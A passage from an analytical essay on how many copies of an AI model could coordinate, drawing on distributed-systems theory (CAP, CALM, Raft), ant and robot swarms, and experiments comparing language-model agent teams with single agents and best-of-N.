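If it doesn't matter which agent collects the facts, the chance of success rises by at most a factor of N. With 1,000 agents, the chance is at most 4.4%.

The collapse in the second column is less of a problem for the many-copies reply than it looks, because it assumes that each message gets only one try. If every sender tries twice and the tries fail independently, q rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and a recipient among 1,000 agents receives every message about 90% of the time. A third try raises this above 99.8%. Repetition can recover lost messages if the recipient knows how many to expect and can ask for the missing ones, but it doesn't help when the recipient misreads a report the same way every time.

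Few strategies need one agent to know everything, either. If each copy depends on facts from only five others, it receives all of them about 95% of the time even without retries, so roughly 950 of the 1,000 copies have what they need. Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage the other 50 can do.

Jha and colleagues also point out that, with N agents, a recipient's inbox can be in 2^(N−1) states, depending on who has reported so far. That is 8 states for four agents and 32,768 for sixteen. No agent could learn a separate response to each, so it has to learn a general rule, such as waiting until it has heard from N − 1 different senders.

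The search formula assumes that copies search independently, but copies with the same weights tend to try the same things. If there is a 50% chance that no copy of the model can solve a problem, adding copies cannot raise the team's chance of success above 50%.

### Trees and summaries

If 1,000 copies each send a report to all the others, one round takes 999,000 deliveries. At 200 tokens per report, each copy has to read about 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the entire context window of some 2025 models before the copy does any work.

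A tree needs far fewer messages. Every ten copies report to one coordinator, every ten coordinators report to another above them, and so on up to a single agent, so no coordinator reads more than ten reports. For 1,000 copies, this takes 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 messages upwards, about as many back down, and 111 additional agents.

Summaries reduce reading by leaving information out. If every coordinator reads ten 200-token reports and passes on one 200-token summary, the top agent reads 2,000 tokens, 1% of the original 200,000. How much the omissions matter depends on what the top agent needs to know. Totals and maximums pass through a tree without loss. In the stock example, each copy can report "one" or "zero", each coordinator can add up the reports, and the top agent gets the exact number of copies in need.

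A tree is much worse at combining details that look unimportant separately. Suppose one copy notices an odd login, another notices that someone has reset a password, and only the two facts together reveal an intruder. If the two copies sit in random places in the tree, the chance that they share a first coordinator is under 1%, and in about 90% of cases only the top coordinator could receive both reports. Each fact has to survive two rounds of summarising to reach the top. If coordinators keep details more or less at random, each fact has a 1 in 100 chance of getting there, and the pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A good coordinator won't choose at random, but it can't know that a login matters when the fact that makes it matter is in another branch. Hayek's complaint about statistics applies to this tree almost word for word.

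Summaries can also change the information they pass on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong message in classical distributed computing is a plain failure, whereas messages between language-model agents can gradually drift in meaning without an obvious error at any step. In a tree with three levels, every fact can drift three times on the way up, and every instruction can drift three times on the way down.

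Trees are also slow. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. An orchestrator reduces the number of channels and conflicting changes, but a single slow agent can hold up everybody. Letting agents pick their own tasks removes that weakness but leads to more messages and more clashes over shared files. If 1,000 copies are each late one time in a hundred, at least one report is late in practically every round, and the top agent has to wait for it or go ahead without it.

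### Agreement when messages fail

Engineers of distributed databases face the same choice in a stricter form. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) informally summarizes the CAP theorem as the rule that a system keeping shared data on several machines can have only two of three properties. Consistency means that every machine gives the same, current answer, availability means that every machine keeps answering, and partition tolerance means that the system keeps working when a network failure cuts some machines off from the rest.

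In the example of the 640-unit stock, a network failure could split the copies into two groups of 500, each with a record that 640 units remain. If both groups keep handing out units, they may promise more than exist. If both stop until the connection returns, copies sit idle even though there are probably enough units. They can avoid this choice by agreeing beforehand that each group may use 320 units. As with other conventions chosen in advance, the drawback is that one group may run out while the other has units to spare.

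Copies also sometimes have to settle on one answer, such as which of two plans to follow. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares debate and voting among language-model agents with consensus protocols such as Raft, which computers use to agree on a decision. Raft treats a decision as final once a majority of the members has recorded it. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two conflicting decisions can't both become final. If the network splits, a side without a majority has to wait.

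Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one member of a group may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the members will ever reach a decision. Practical systems cope with this by using time-outs. They never record conflicting decisions, but they can stall.

Consensus among a thousand copies takes less work than it sounds, because not all of them have to take part. Five machines can keep the official list of decisions, carry on if two of them fail, and let everyone else read the list. These five machines are a centre, but they hold only the group's decisions, and the copies don't have to send them their local knowledge. A centre like this therefore does little to weaken the argument that many copies escape the critique of central planning.

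The comparison with Raft is also weaker because a consensus protocol ensures that all members record the same decision, not that the decision is good. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that traditional models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failures, such as a crash, while a language model can fail by misunderstanding something. Copies with the same weights may well misunderstand it in the same way, and would then vote unanimously for a mistaken decision.

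### Which tasks need no coordination

Hellerstein and Alvaro report that state-of-the-art systems for storing simple records across many processors can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. One system that avoided coordination ran more than a hundred times faster, so it is useful to know when a group can work without it.

According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), within a broad class of programs, those that can run consistently without coordination are exactly the monotonic ones. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never forces it to withdraw one. In symbols, if the information S is part of the information T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T), where P(S) is the set of conclusions the program draws from S. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it.

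Two examples from *Keeping CALM* show the difference. In a database, two transactions may each be waiting for the other, so neither can finish. Any machine that has collected enough reports to detect this deadlock can announce it immediately, because no later report will change that conclusion. By contrast, a machine has to check with all the others before deleting data that seems to have no remaining references, because a machine it hasn't heard from may hold one.

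Much of the work copies might do in a strategy is monotonic. They can collect facts or look for a flaw in a program, and a flaw that one copy finds stays found. Releasing the program because nobody has found a flaw isn't monotonic, since it depends on having heard from every copy. Neither is spending from a shared budget, or choosing one plan and dropping the others. Ameloot's work also showed that monotonic programs are exactly those that don't need to know which machines belong to the network. This fits the pooling example, where a recipient has to know how many reports to wait for.

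Clever design can reduce a task's need for coordination. In Amazon's design for a shopping cart, several servers record a customer's changes, possibly in different orders. Deleting an item would normally cause trouble, because a server might receive the deletion before the addition. In Amazon's design, each server keeps one list of added items and one of deleted items. Both lists only ever grow, so any two servers can merge theirs without conflict. Only the checkout still needed coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a later improvement in which the customer's browser sends a list of all its changes with the checkout request, and each server waits until it has received every change on the list.

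*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome and identifies where they need coordination. Hellerstein calls a decision a commitment if it rules out something that could still have happened and that no remaining outcome covers. In an election with three voters, a machine can announce the winner once two ballots agree, even though the third is missing. Closing the polls while the count is one to one is a commitment, because the third ballot could still have decided the result. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 copies vote on a plan, each can act once it has seen 501 votes in favour, but not when the plan is merely ahead. Hellerstein also shows that a system can make all its commitments at an early stage so that later stages need none. One such arrangement is to have many copies work from a shared list of decisions.

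Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem for systems in which messages can take any length of time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half fails when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages, so some non-monotonic programs count as coordination-free in that setting. The exception is limited, because all the machines have to wait for each round to end, which Hellerstein and Alvaro class as a form of coordination.

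Some tasks can also tolerate a slightly wrong answer. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention Hogwild!, a method for training machine-learning models in parallel in which the processors don't coordinate, yet training still converges under the same conditions as a synchronised version. They leave open how far this extends to other problems.

A group can also skip coordination and repair the damage later. When a shop takes an order, it should reduce its stock count, which isn't a monotonic step, but checking every order against every warehouse would often require too much integration between systems. Shops therefore accept the order and, if the item has run out, send an apology and perhaps a coupon. Copies that overdraw a shared budget could similarly return a few purchases. This works only where somebody can undo the action or make up for it. If two copies send conflicting offers in a negotiation,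 the other side still knows both offers after an apology.

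## Insects, robots and simulated agents that coordinate through their surroundings

Some very large groups in nature coordinate with hardly any messages. Termites build mounds and ants keep up long supply lines without a foreman, largely by stigmergy, the process that also coordinated Herbert's modules. *Buzz* (2015), which presents a programming language for robot swarms, explains that in nest building one insect alters the nest and the change triggers a response from another, although the two never interact directly.

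### Ant trails

An ant that has found food lays a scent, or pheromone, on its way home. Other ants that come across the scent tend to follow it, and they lay more if they find food. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the classic illustration of stigmergy, since successful routes get stronger without the ants sending each other messages.

Suppose two paths lead from a nest to some food, and the round trip takes two minutes on one and four on the other. A hundred ants set off together and split evenly, because neither path has any scent. After two minutes, the 50 ants on the short path are home and have left scent along all of it. The 50 on the long path have only just reached the food, where they can smell the short path and may take it home. Ants leaving the nest now find scent only on the short path. The colony settles on the shorter path although no ant has compared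 the two.

The trail is a model of the world that the ants keep on the ground, and it can go out of date. Suppose the short path opens an hour after the long one. If the old trail has ten times as much scent as the new one, and ants choose in proportion to the square of the scent (a common simple assumption), only one ant in 101 takes the shortcut. Evaporation keeps the model up to date. A scent that halves every ten minutes falls to a sixty-fourth of its strength in an hour if no ant renews it, so a trail to exhausted food soon disappears. Faster evaporation would clear old trails sooner, but trails to distant food might fade before ants could renew them.

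Evaporation doesn't help when ants keep renewing a trail that leads nowhere. Army ants are almost blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead. If a group loses the main column and its front ants run into their own trail, the group starts walking in a circle. Each lap adds scent, which draws in more ants, and the ants can keep circling until many of them die of exhaustion. Every ant is following the rule that normally leads it to food, but the rule fails here because a trail smells much the same whether or not it leads anywhere.

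Copies of an AI could make the same mistake. Suppose one copy writes in a shared folder that a supplier has closed, and a second copy reads this and repeats it in its own notes. A third copy finds both notes and concludes that two copies have checked, so nobody contacts the supplier again. Unlike ants, copies can guard against this by recording in each note who checked, how and when.

Robots can get stuck like this too. In 2026 Harvard engineers presented ant-like robots that used a webcam and projected light in place of scent. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Harvard engineers built ant-like robots that work together without central control*, the robots' own signals could trap them. The same robots could either build or excavate, and Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, reports that the team identified the parameters behind each behaviour. So although the robots followed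 local rules, whoever set the parameters decided whether they built or excavated.

### A thousand robots and a picture

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal, also at Harvard, got 1,024 small robots to arrange themselves into shapes. Most earlier groups of robots had 10 to 50 members. Each robot, called a Kilobot, is about three centimetres wide, slides using vibrating motors and exchanges infrared messages with robots up to ten centimetres away. It can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction, and it cannot sense its own position.

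The three researchers fixed a good deal in advance. Every robot had the same program, which included a picture of the target shape. The robots started packed together in one group, and a person placed four specially programmed robots beside it to mark where the shape should go. After that, the robots followed local rules:

1. The four markers send out a count, which goes up by one each time a robot passes it on, so every robot knows roughly how many steps it is from the markers.
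2. A robot that can tell from its neighbours' counts that it is on the outer edge of the group may start to move. A random draw holds some of these robots back to prevent jams.
3. The moving robot follows the edge of the group until it reaches the markers.
4. Once it can measure its distance to three or more robots that know their positions, and that don't stand in one line, it calculates its own position. Later robots can then use it as a reference point.
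5. Inside the shape, it stops when it is about to leave the shape again or when it is next to a stopped robot with the same count.

The full swarm made two shapes, each in about 12 hours. The robots completed these and 11 smaller trials without human help, but jams formed behind slow robots. Moving robots also pushed waiting ones out of place, which left sharp edges that caused more collisions. Because each robot estimated its position from its neighbours' estimates of their own, small errors could build up and warp the finished shape, much as they had warped the early robots' maps.

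A robot with a stalled motor could also block the robots behind it. In a group this size, if each robot had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any hour, a 12-hour run would have about 12 stalls. To deal with stalls, the researchers had neighbouring robots check on each other. A robot cannot sense a stall directly, but when it stalls, its distances to its neighbours stop changing as they should. It can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it.

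This is good evidence for part of the many-copies reply. Identical units with poor senses carried out a plan and repaired many of their own errors, and no central computer directed them while they ran. But the plan itself, a picture, came from a centre. It was also undemanding, because it never had to change and any robot could fill any place in it. Rubenstein told National Geographic that he would like robots to work out for themselves what their surroundings require, as fire ants do when they reach water and form a bridge. He called that "a whole other level of intelligence". Nagpal's group had also made termite-inspired robots that build together, but the Wyss Institute, a research centre at Harvard, said that nobody had yet demonstrated their algorithm in a very large swarm.

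### Robots in one another's way

Robots that collect objects in groups get in one another's way. Goldberg and Mataric (1997), in *Interference as a Tool for Designing and Evaluating Multi-Robot Controllers*, treated this interference as something an engineer could use to design and judge control programs. In *Robust Behavior-Based Control for Distributed Multi-Robot Collection Tasks*, Goldberg and Matarić started with a basic program for collection, a type of task that includes clearing mines and toxic waste. They then derived two variations that arranged the work differently in space and time and performed very differently. Their programs also kept working when individual robots failed.

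A simple calculation shows why arrangement matters so much. Suppose a robot takes 100 seconds to find an object and carry it home, then 5 seconds to drop it at a door that admits one robot at a time. At best, 21 robots can keep the door constantly busy, so a 22nd adds nothing. If the queue also blocks robots that are trying to leave, fewer objects get delivered.

Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus found this pattern when they compared robot groups that used different coordination methods. Each added robot contributed more than the last only up to a certain group size, beyond which the group's productivity fell. That size depended on the coordination method, and groups with more interference produced less. *Mathematical Model of Foraging in a Group of Robots* predicts that even without a door, a group of robots that only pick things up will improve less than proportionally as it grows, because the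 robots compete for space.

Copies of an AI don't take up floor space, but they can still have to wait for the same file, test machine or customer. The work on robots suggests that the rules for sharing such bottlenecks may matter more than the number of copies.

### SwarmWorld

Unlike ants and Kilobots, which follow fixed rules, agents that run on language models can invent things and write programs. Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT tested what a large group of such agents could build in SwarmWorld, a simulation they published in August 2026. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a map of 72 by 54 squares, with scattered materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed, and regular droughts, storms and pollution. The researchers placed 200 agents on it, all with the same starting point and no assigned jobs. Their one long-term task was to find materials, run experiments and build programmable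 devices that would make the environment more resilient.

The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Messages, notes, teaching and trade | Copying others' programs | Seeing others' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| 100 agents, each alone in its own world | No | No | No |

Agents could inherit each other's work without conversation. One agent had built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Agents also took on different jobs without being assigned them, with some roaming and experimenting while others stayed near the machines to build and maintain them.

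For the final test, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed the machines left behind to more droughts, storms and pollution, and scored how much service the machines kept up. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25% more than the separate worlds' 0.0356, even though the separate worlds' score came from the best results out of 100. Agents that could see one another's machines therefore beat best-of-N without messages or copied programs.

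Isolated agents, however, remained competitive at producing the single strongest device, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by a technology research institute. Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, quotes the paper's description of a "bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when the aim is to build and maintain many technologies together. This fits the earlier distinction between searching and pooling, since machines that work together need to complement each other.

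Conditions in SwarmWorld also favored stigmergy. Agents chose from fixed types of action, and a deterministic simulator computed which ones worked, so a device built by one agent stayed in place and behaved predictably for the next. With about 19 squares per agent, other agents' machines were usually nearby. Copies working across the internet would have a harder time finding each other's traces, which other people may have moved or deleted.

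### Agents that don't know they have company

In SwarmWorld, the shared world was part of the task. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would coordinate without being told that other agents existed. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem and access to a store for intermediate results, which the instructions presented as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents held halves of one problem. In one run, the first could calculate 34 and the second 39, but each had to report the product, 1,326, which it could get only by reading what the other had saved.

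With a shared store, both agents reported the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the experiment, which another researcher built independently, they did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store with an identical interface, no pair succeeded in either version.

The coordination depended on an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting an answer. Without it, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 1 run out of 50, instead of all 50. They checked the workspace once at the start, when it was empty, and didn't look again after the other agent had written to it. Models also differed in whether they saved an intermediate result at all. Shared surroundings can replace messages, but only if agents leave traces and keep looking for them.

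### Whether strategy has the same features

In all these cases, the goal came from outside the group and stayed the same. Evolution shaped what ants look for, and researchers chose the Kilobots' picture and SwarmWorld's task. Copies of an AI could also get a fixed goal from their training or their operator. The difficulty comes when the copies have to drop an intermediate aim. Every copy working towards it has to stop, but the notes and half-finished files will keep attracting copies until somebody clears them away.

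The work was also repetitive. A colony makes thousands of foraging trips, so losing one ant matters little and good routes have time to build up scent. Some strategic work is similarly repetitive, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws, and there the insect and robot evidence supports the reply. But a group launches a particular product or signs a particular agreement only once, so it has no traces from earlier attempts to guide it. Strategic work also has to be coherent. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues (2026) had about 40 people write a story and a discussion paper by stigmergy. The results were creative but not very coherent, although people can plan far better than ants. The researchers suggest adding "metamarks", traces that guide later contributions, and allowing more time to refine and integrate the text.

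Finally, the agents in these experiments did not face an opponent. SwarmWorld's storms did damage, but they didn't target the agents' weakest defences, as an opponent would. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, reports that teams of 50 agents failed in Minecraft, a game whose monsters attack players. They failed because they fell into a paralysing bureaucracy, so the result is better evidence about the agents' organisation than about enemies.

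An opponent can also use the traces. Some blind snakes find ants by following the ants' trails. In the experiment with the shared store, entries carried no author's name, so a false number from an intruder would have looked like any other entry. One agent read a wrong value that another agent had saved under the same entry name, but rejected it because it could work out the right answer itself. The two agents that needed each other's halves had no such check. Signed entries would make forgery harder, but copies would then need a list of trusted signatures, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

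## Experiments comparing teams of copies with single agents

A team of copies can beat a single copy simply by doing more work. Suppose one copy solves a problem 30% of the time. If four copies work separately and their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. A team of four that exchanges messages and succeeds 60% of the time has doubled the single copy's rate, but it would do better if the copies worked separately.

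An experiment on the many-copies reply therefore needs two comparisons. The first is between the team and a single agent with the same total budget of tokens or time. The second is between the team and best-of-N, in which copies work without communicating and the best attempt counts. Each of these copies gets the same allowance as a member of the team. Best-of-N slightly overstates how well the separate copies do, because it assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a program either passes or fails its tests, but hard when four copies produce four different sales forecasts.

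Researchers also have to choose how to match computing budgets. They can split one agent's budget among the team, or give each member a full budget and compare the team with the same number of separate agents. The two methods can give opposite results for the same copies on the same task.

### One budget, divided

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, split the budget. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Instructions and tools stayed the same across arrangements, and the reasoning in each attempt came to about 4,800 tokens on average, whether one agent did all of it or several shared it. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

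- independent, in which agents work separately and a program joins their outputs end to end;
- decentralised, in which agents debate with each other in rounds until they reach a consensus;
- centralised, in which an orchestrator directs the others and checks their results;
- hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs the others but they can also message each other.

The study compares teams with a single agent given the same budget. It doesn't compare them with best-of-N, because its independent team has no step that selects the best output.

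| Task | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

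The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 9.2% gain on web navigation means decentralised teams succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a single agent. On a sixth set of tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands, independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Over all six sets, the average team did 0.3% worse than one agent.

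In the planning tasks, agents craft objects in Minecraft from the materials they have. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while a second went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined three useful reports.

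Kim and colleagues trace the losses mainly to the divided budget. Tracking the state of a plan uses most of an agent's tokens, and messages must come out of the rest. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, decentralised teams 26, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. With 4,800 tokens in total, a single agent would have about 670 per turn and a decentralised team about 180.

Their other explanation is that errors spread. They used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent as 1. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. When agents work separately, any agent's mistake goes straight into the joined output. Agents in a debate can challenge it, and an orchestrator can catch it before merging the results. For example, independent teams left out a fact they had already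 established in 24.1% of cases, decentralised teams in 11.2% and centralised teams in 8.3%.

The 17.2 figure makes this explanation look stronger than it is. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, so independent teams did not fail 17 times as often. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 combinations, error amplification had no significant separate effect once the model included the other drawbacks of coordination. They also used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six sets of tasks, so the figure can't explain why centralised teams gained 81% in finance and lost 50% in planning. The spread of errors may help explain why independent teams came last in every row of the table. The divided budget seems to me the better explanation for the planning result, since centralised teams contained errors best but did worse there than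 decentralised teams.

Kim and colleagues also report that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to lower the score, because there is little left to gain and messages still use tokens. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistical model represents it with a term that multiplies the single agent's score by the number of agents, and that term is only suggestive after they correct for testing many terms at once. Decentralised teams were an exception on the office tasks, where they gained slightly even though one agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

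### Facts that start out scattered

In those tasks, one agent could in principle have looked up everything it needed, whereas the man on the spot is useful because he knows something that others don't. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent data that no other agent could see and asked the group for an answer that depended on all of it. The agents had no assigned roles and up to 100 rounds to communicate. Depending on the run, they could message one another individually, broadcast to everyone, or read and write shared files.

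The 30 tasks fall into three levels:

- Level I tasks need a total or a maximum, so one agent can collect a single partial result from each of the others.
- Level II tasks make each agent depend mainly on its neighbours, as in a running total, where an agent needs the sum of everything before its own numbers.
- Level III tasks, such as sorting one long list, may need data to pass between any two agents.

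Liu and colleagues define the relative coordination cost of a team of k agents as

1 − SR(k) / SR(1),

where SR(k) is the success rate of k agents that each hold a kth of the data, and SR(1) is the success rate of one agent that holds all of it. A cost of 0 means that scattering the data did no harm, and a cost of 100% means that the team never succeeded. Their figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, include these:

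| Level | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | Cost | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| II | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| III | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

Two agents that only had to tell each other what they held lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate. At fifty agents, the loss was 80% on Level II and 100% on Level III. But the data grew with the team, and the single agent also got much worse. On Level III, the team of fifty fell 27 percentage points short of the single agent, while the team of two fell 39 points short. The percentage loss is larger at fifty because the single agent's own success rate was so much lower.

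The teams also had more compute. Fifty agents with 100 rounds each could do far more thinking than one agent answering directly, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to have caused their losses. The single agent's advantage was that it could read all the data at once. Each agent's data averaged about 312 tokens, so the data for a hundred agents came to only about 31,000 tokens. Outside the experiment, there are often too many facts for one agent to read, or they are too hard to write down, and an operator can't use a single agent this way.

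Of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average of 36.9%. Its teams of 100 still succeeded about 41% of the time on Level I, where the tree of summaries from the mathematics of coordination would have worked perfectly. Its teams of fifty or more never succeeded on Level III.

Many groups found a sensible way to organise themselves without instructions. When the task was to find the largest number, twenty agents sent nearly all their messages to one of them, which is the best arrangement for that task. They failed later, when they had to combine their data. Liu and colleagues classified the failures in about 300 runs, some of which failed in more than one way. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer too early. One agent in a group of 100 did so after contacting 28 others, and gave 208 when the correct answer was 114. According to the CALM theorem, deciding that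 all the data has arrived is a step that needs coordination. In 30% of the runs, the agents disagreed. In one of these, 100 agents gave twelve different values for a checksum, although 86 of them gave the same one. In 29%, an agent had all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case by a single unit.

Leaders that emerged on their own didn't help with the hardest tasks. On Level III, runs in which one agent received far more messages than average never succeeded, while a third of the runs without such a hub did. Liu and colleagues think the hub was overloaded with data. Shared files, the closest thing in the experiment to an ant trail, gave DeepSeek its lowest score and ranked second for the other two models.

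Liu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the trend across team sizes is more reliable than any single result. Their scoring is also strict because it counts how many agents submit the right answer, whereas in a real organisation it might be enough for one agent to know it.

### Sharing evidence while the search is running

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave every copy a full budget and compared teams with best-of-N. Team members ran the same model with the same instructions. They had private working folders, shared files and a common log, but no leader or roles. The designers did give them a protocol. Each copy claimed a numbered slot, announced an approach that nobody else had claimed, and posted its results with evidence. It adopted another copy's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, while keeping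 some variation of its own. A designer has to work out conventions like these beforehand.

Park and colleagues' main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has six to ten levels. The researchers ran the copies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it still fails most of the games, while newer models such as GPT-6 Astra handle them easily. Averaged over 25 games, teams of three finished a game in 4.6% of trials, against 1.4% for best-of-three, and teams of five did so in 8.0%, against 2.2% for best-of-five. Matching the team of three would take 13 independent copies, and matching the team of five would take 33.

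Most of that gain came from very few games. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games, and two of those account for more than four fifths of their 8% average finish rate. In one of the two, teams of five finished 65% of the time, while none of 64 copies working alone finished. The benefit in the other games was smaller but fairly general. Measured by the furthest level reached, teams of five did better than best-of-five in 18 games and worse in seven, and their largest loss was under one level.

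Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a small model. A task has m stages, and X_ij is the time that copy i needs to get through stage j. If k copies work alone, the first one to finish takes

T_best = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im).

If the copies share each completed stage, all of them continue from wherever the fastest copy has got to, and the team takes

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + … + (min over i of X_im).

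Suppose copy A needs one hour for the first stage of a task and five for the second, while copy B needs four and then two. Alone, each takes six hours. If they share results, A finishes the first stage after one hour and B then does the second in two, so the task takes three hours. In this model the team is never slower than a single copy, and its lead grows with the number of stages. With only one stage, the team takes as long as the fastest copy alone, so sharing gains nothing. This is a third case beside the pooling and searching that the theory distinguishes, because any copy could do the whole task alone, but what one finds shortens the work of the others.

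The model assumes that handing over a result has no overhead, that the copies keep searching in different directions afterwards, and that they can tell when a stage is complete. The task, packing irregular pieces into a rectangle as tightly as possible, met the last condition because a scorer rated each attempt. Twenty teams of three copies each worked for three hours. In the best run, one copy proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its own program was too slow to help. A second copy rebuilt the method from the first copy's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third then counted contact with the rectangle's edges as well. The team scored 0.945, where 1 would mean no wasted space. The best of 60 copies working alone for three hours scored 0.883. Those 60 copies used the same total agent-hours as the 20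 teams.

In longer runs, teams of four again scored higher than single copies, with 0.922 against 0.893 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.910 against 0.891 for Sonnet 4.6. Only two teams per model ran at that length, against twelve single copies. Each figure is the score of the best run, so the results show what a team can reach more than what it usually does.

The teams started slowly. In the ARC games, best-of-N led until each copy had produced about 400,000 tokens. In a 96-hour task on compressing a program that reads handwritten digits, a team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol trailed four independent copies for roughly the first hour and 100,000 tokens. The team finished with a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent copy and 2,461 for the best human-made program. Park and colleagues call the early lag a coordination tax. Copies spend time claiming approaches and posting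 notes before any of them has a result worth sharing.

They also tested teams that had to divide one copy's budget. In one of the two games used, teams of five finished 65% of the time when each member had a full budget. When the members split one full budget equally, no team got past the first level, and a single copy with that whole budget did better. A single copy with five times the usual budget still finished at most 10% of the time, so neither more tokens nor more copies would have been enough without the other.

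This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier study. Kim and colleagues gave a whole team about 4,800 tokens, less than an eightieth of what each copy in the ARC games produced before its team caught up. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the ways of counting tokens differ. Still, teams with so few tokens probably stopped before the benefits of coordination could make up for its overhead.

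When the copies couldn't reliably judge their own progress, sharing also lost the large advantage it had in the other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 realistic command-line tasks, pairs of copies that talked solved 60.7%, a single copy 52.5% and best-of-two 62.4%. The official checker ran only after the copies had finished, and the checks available to them before then could miss part of the task. One check confirmed that people could subscribe to a mailing list but didn't test sending an announcement. The difference between 60.7% and 62.4% is too small to mean much, particularly with only two trials per task for the talking pairs.

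### Training copies to cooperate

None of the experiments so far trained models for this kind of teamwork. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies on two tasks, one that requires pooling and one that any copy can do alone. They used versions of Qwen3 that are tiny by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters for the pooling task and 1.7 billion for the other.

In the pooling task, each copy received one number between 1 and 99, and the team had to produce all the numbers in order. A team succeeded if at least one member submitted the full list. Every member then got the same reward,

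R = S × (1 − 0.25 f),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and f is the fraction of the team's token allowance that it used. The last term discourages chatter without ever making a failure worth more than a success. For each problem, eight teams tried independently. Training strengthened whatever the better teams had done, including their messages, and didn't try to work out which member deserved the credit.

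The teams succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93% of the time afterwards. Teams trained to imitate successful attempts reached 35%, and teams in which each copy earned a reward only for its own correct list reached 13%.

Under the shared reward, the copies learned a simple protocol in which each broadcasts its number exactly once. Early on, about half the teams included a copy that never sent its number, but by the end about 80% of teams followed the protocol fully. Under individual rewards, the copies learned to read first and send later, and many stopped sending altogether, because a copy's number helps only its teammates. This happened even though the copies had identical weights and could talk freely. The many-copies reply relies on copies with the same weights roughly sharing aims. This result shows that whether they do depends on what training rewarded, since the same weights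 can lead every copy to withhold information.

The trained protocol carried over to somewhat larger teams. At eight members, teams trained on the shared reward succeeded more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation, and they kept a clear lead at twelve. At sixteen, every method struggled, because learning when to speak didn't make it easier for a copy to collect fifteen messages and keep track of who sent them within the same token allowance it had with three teammates.

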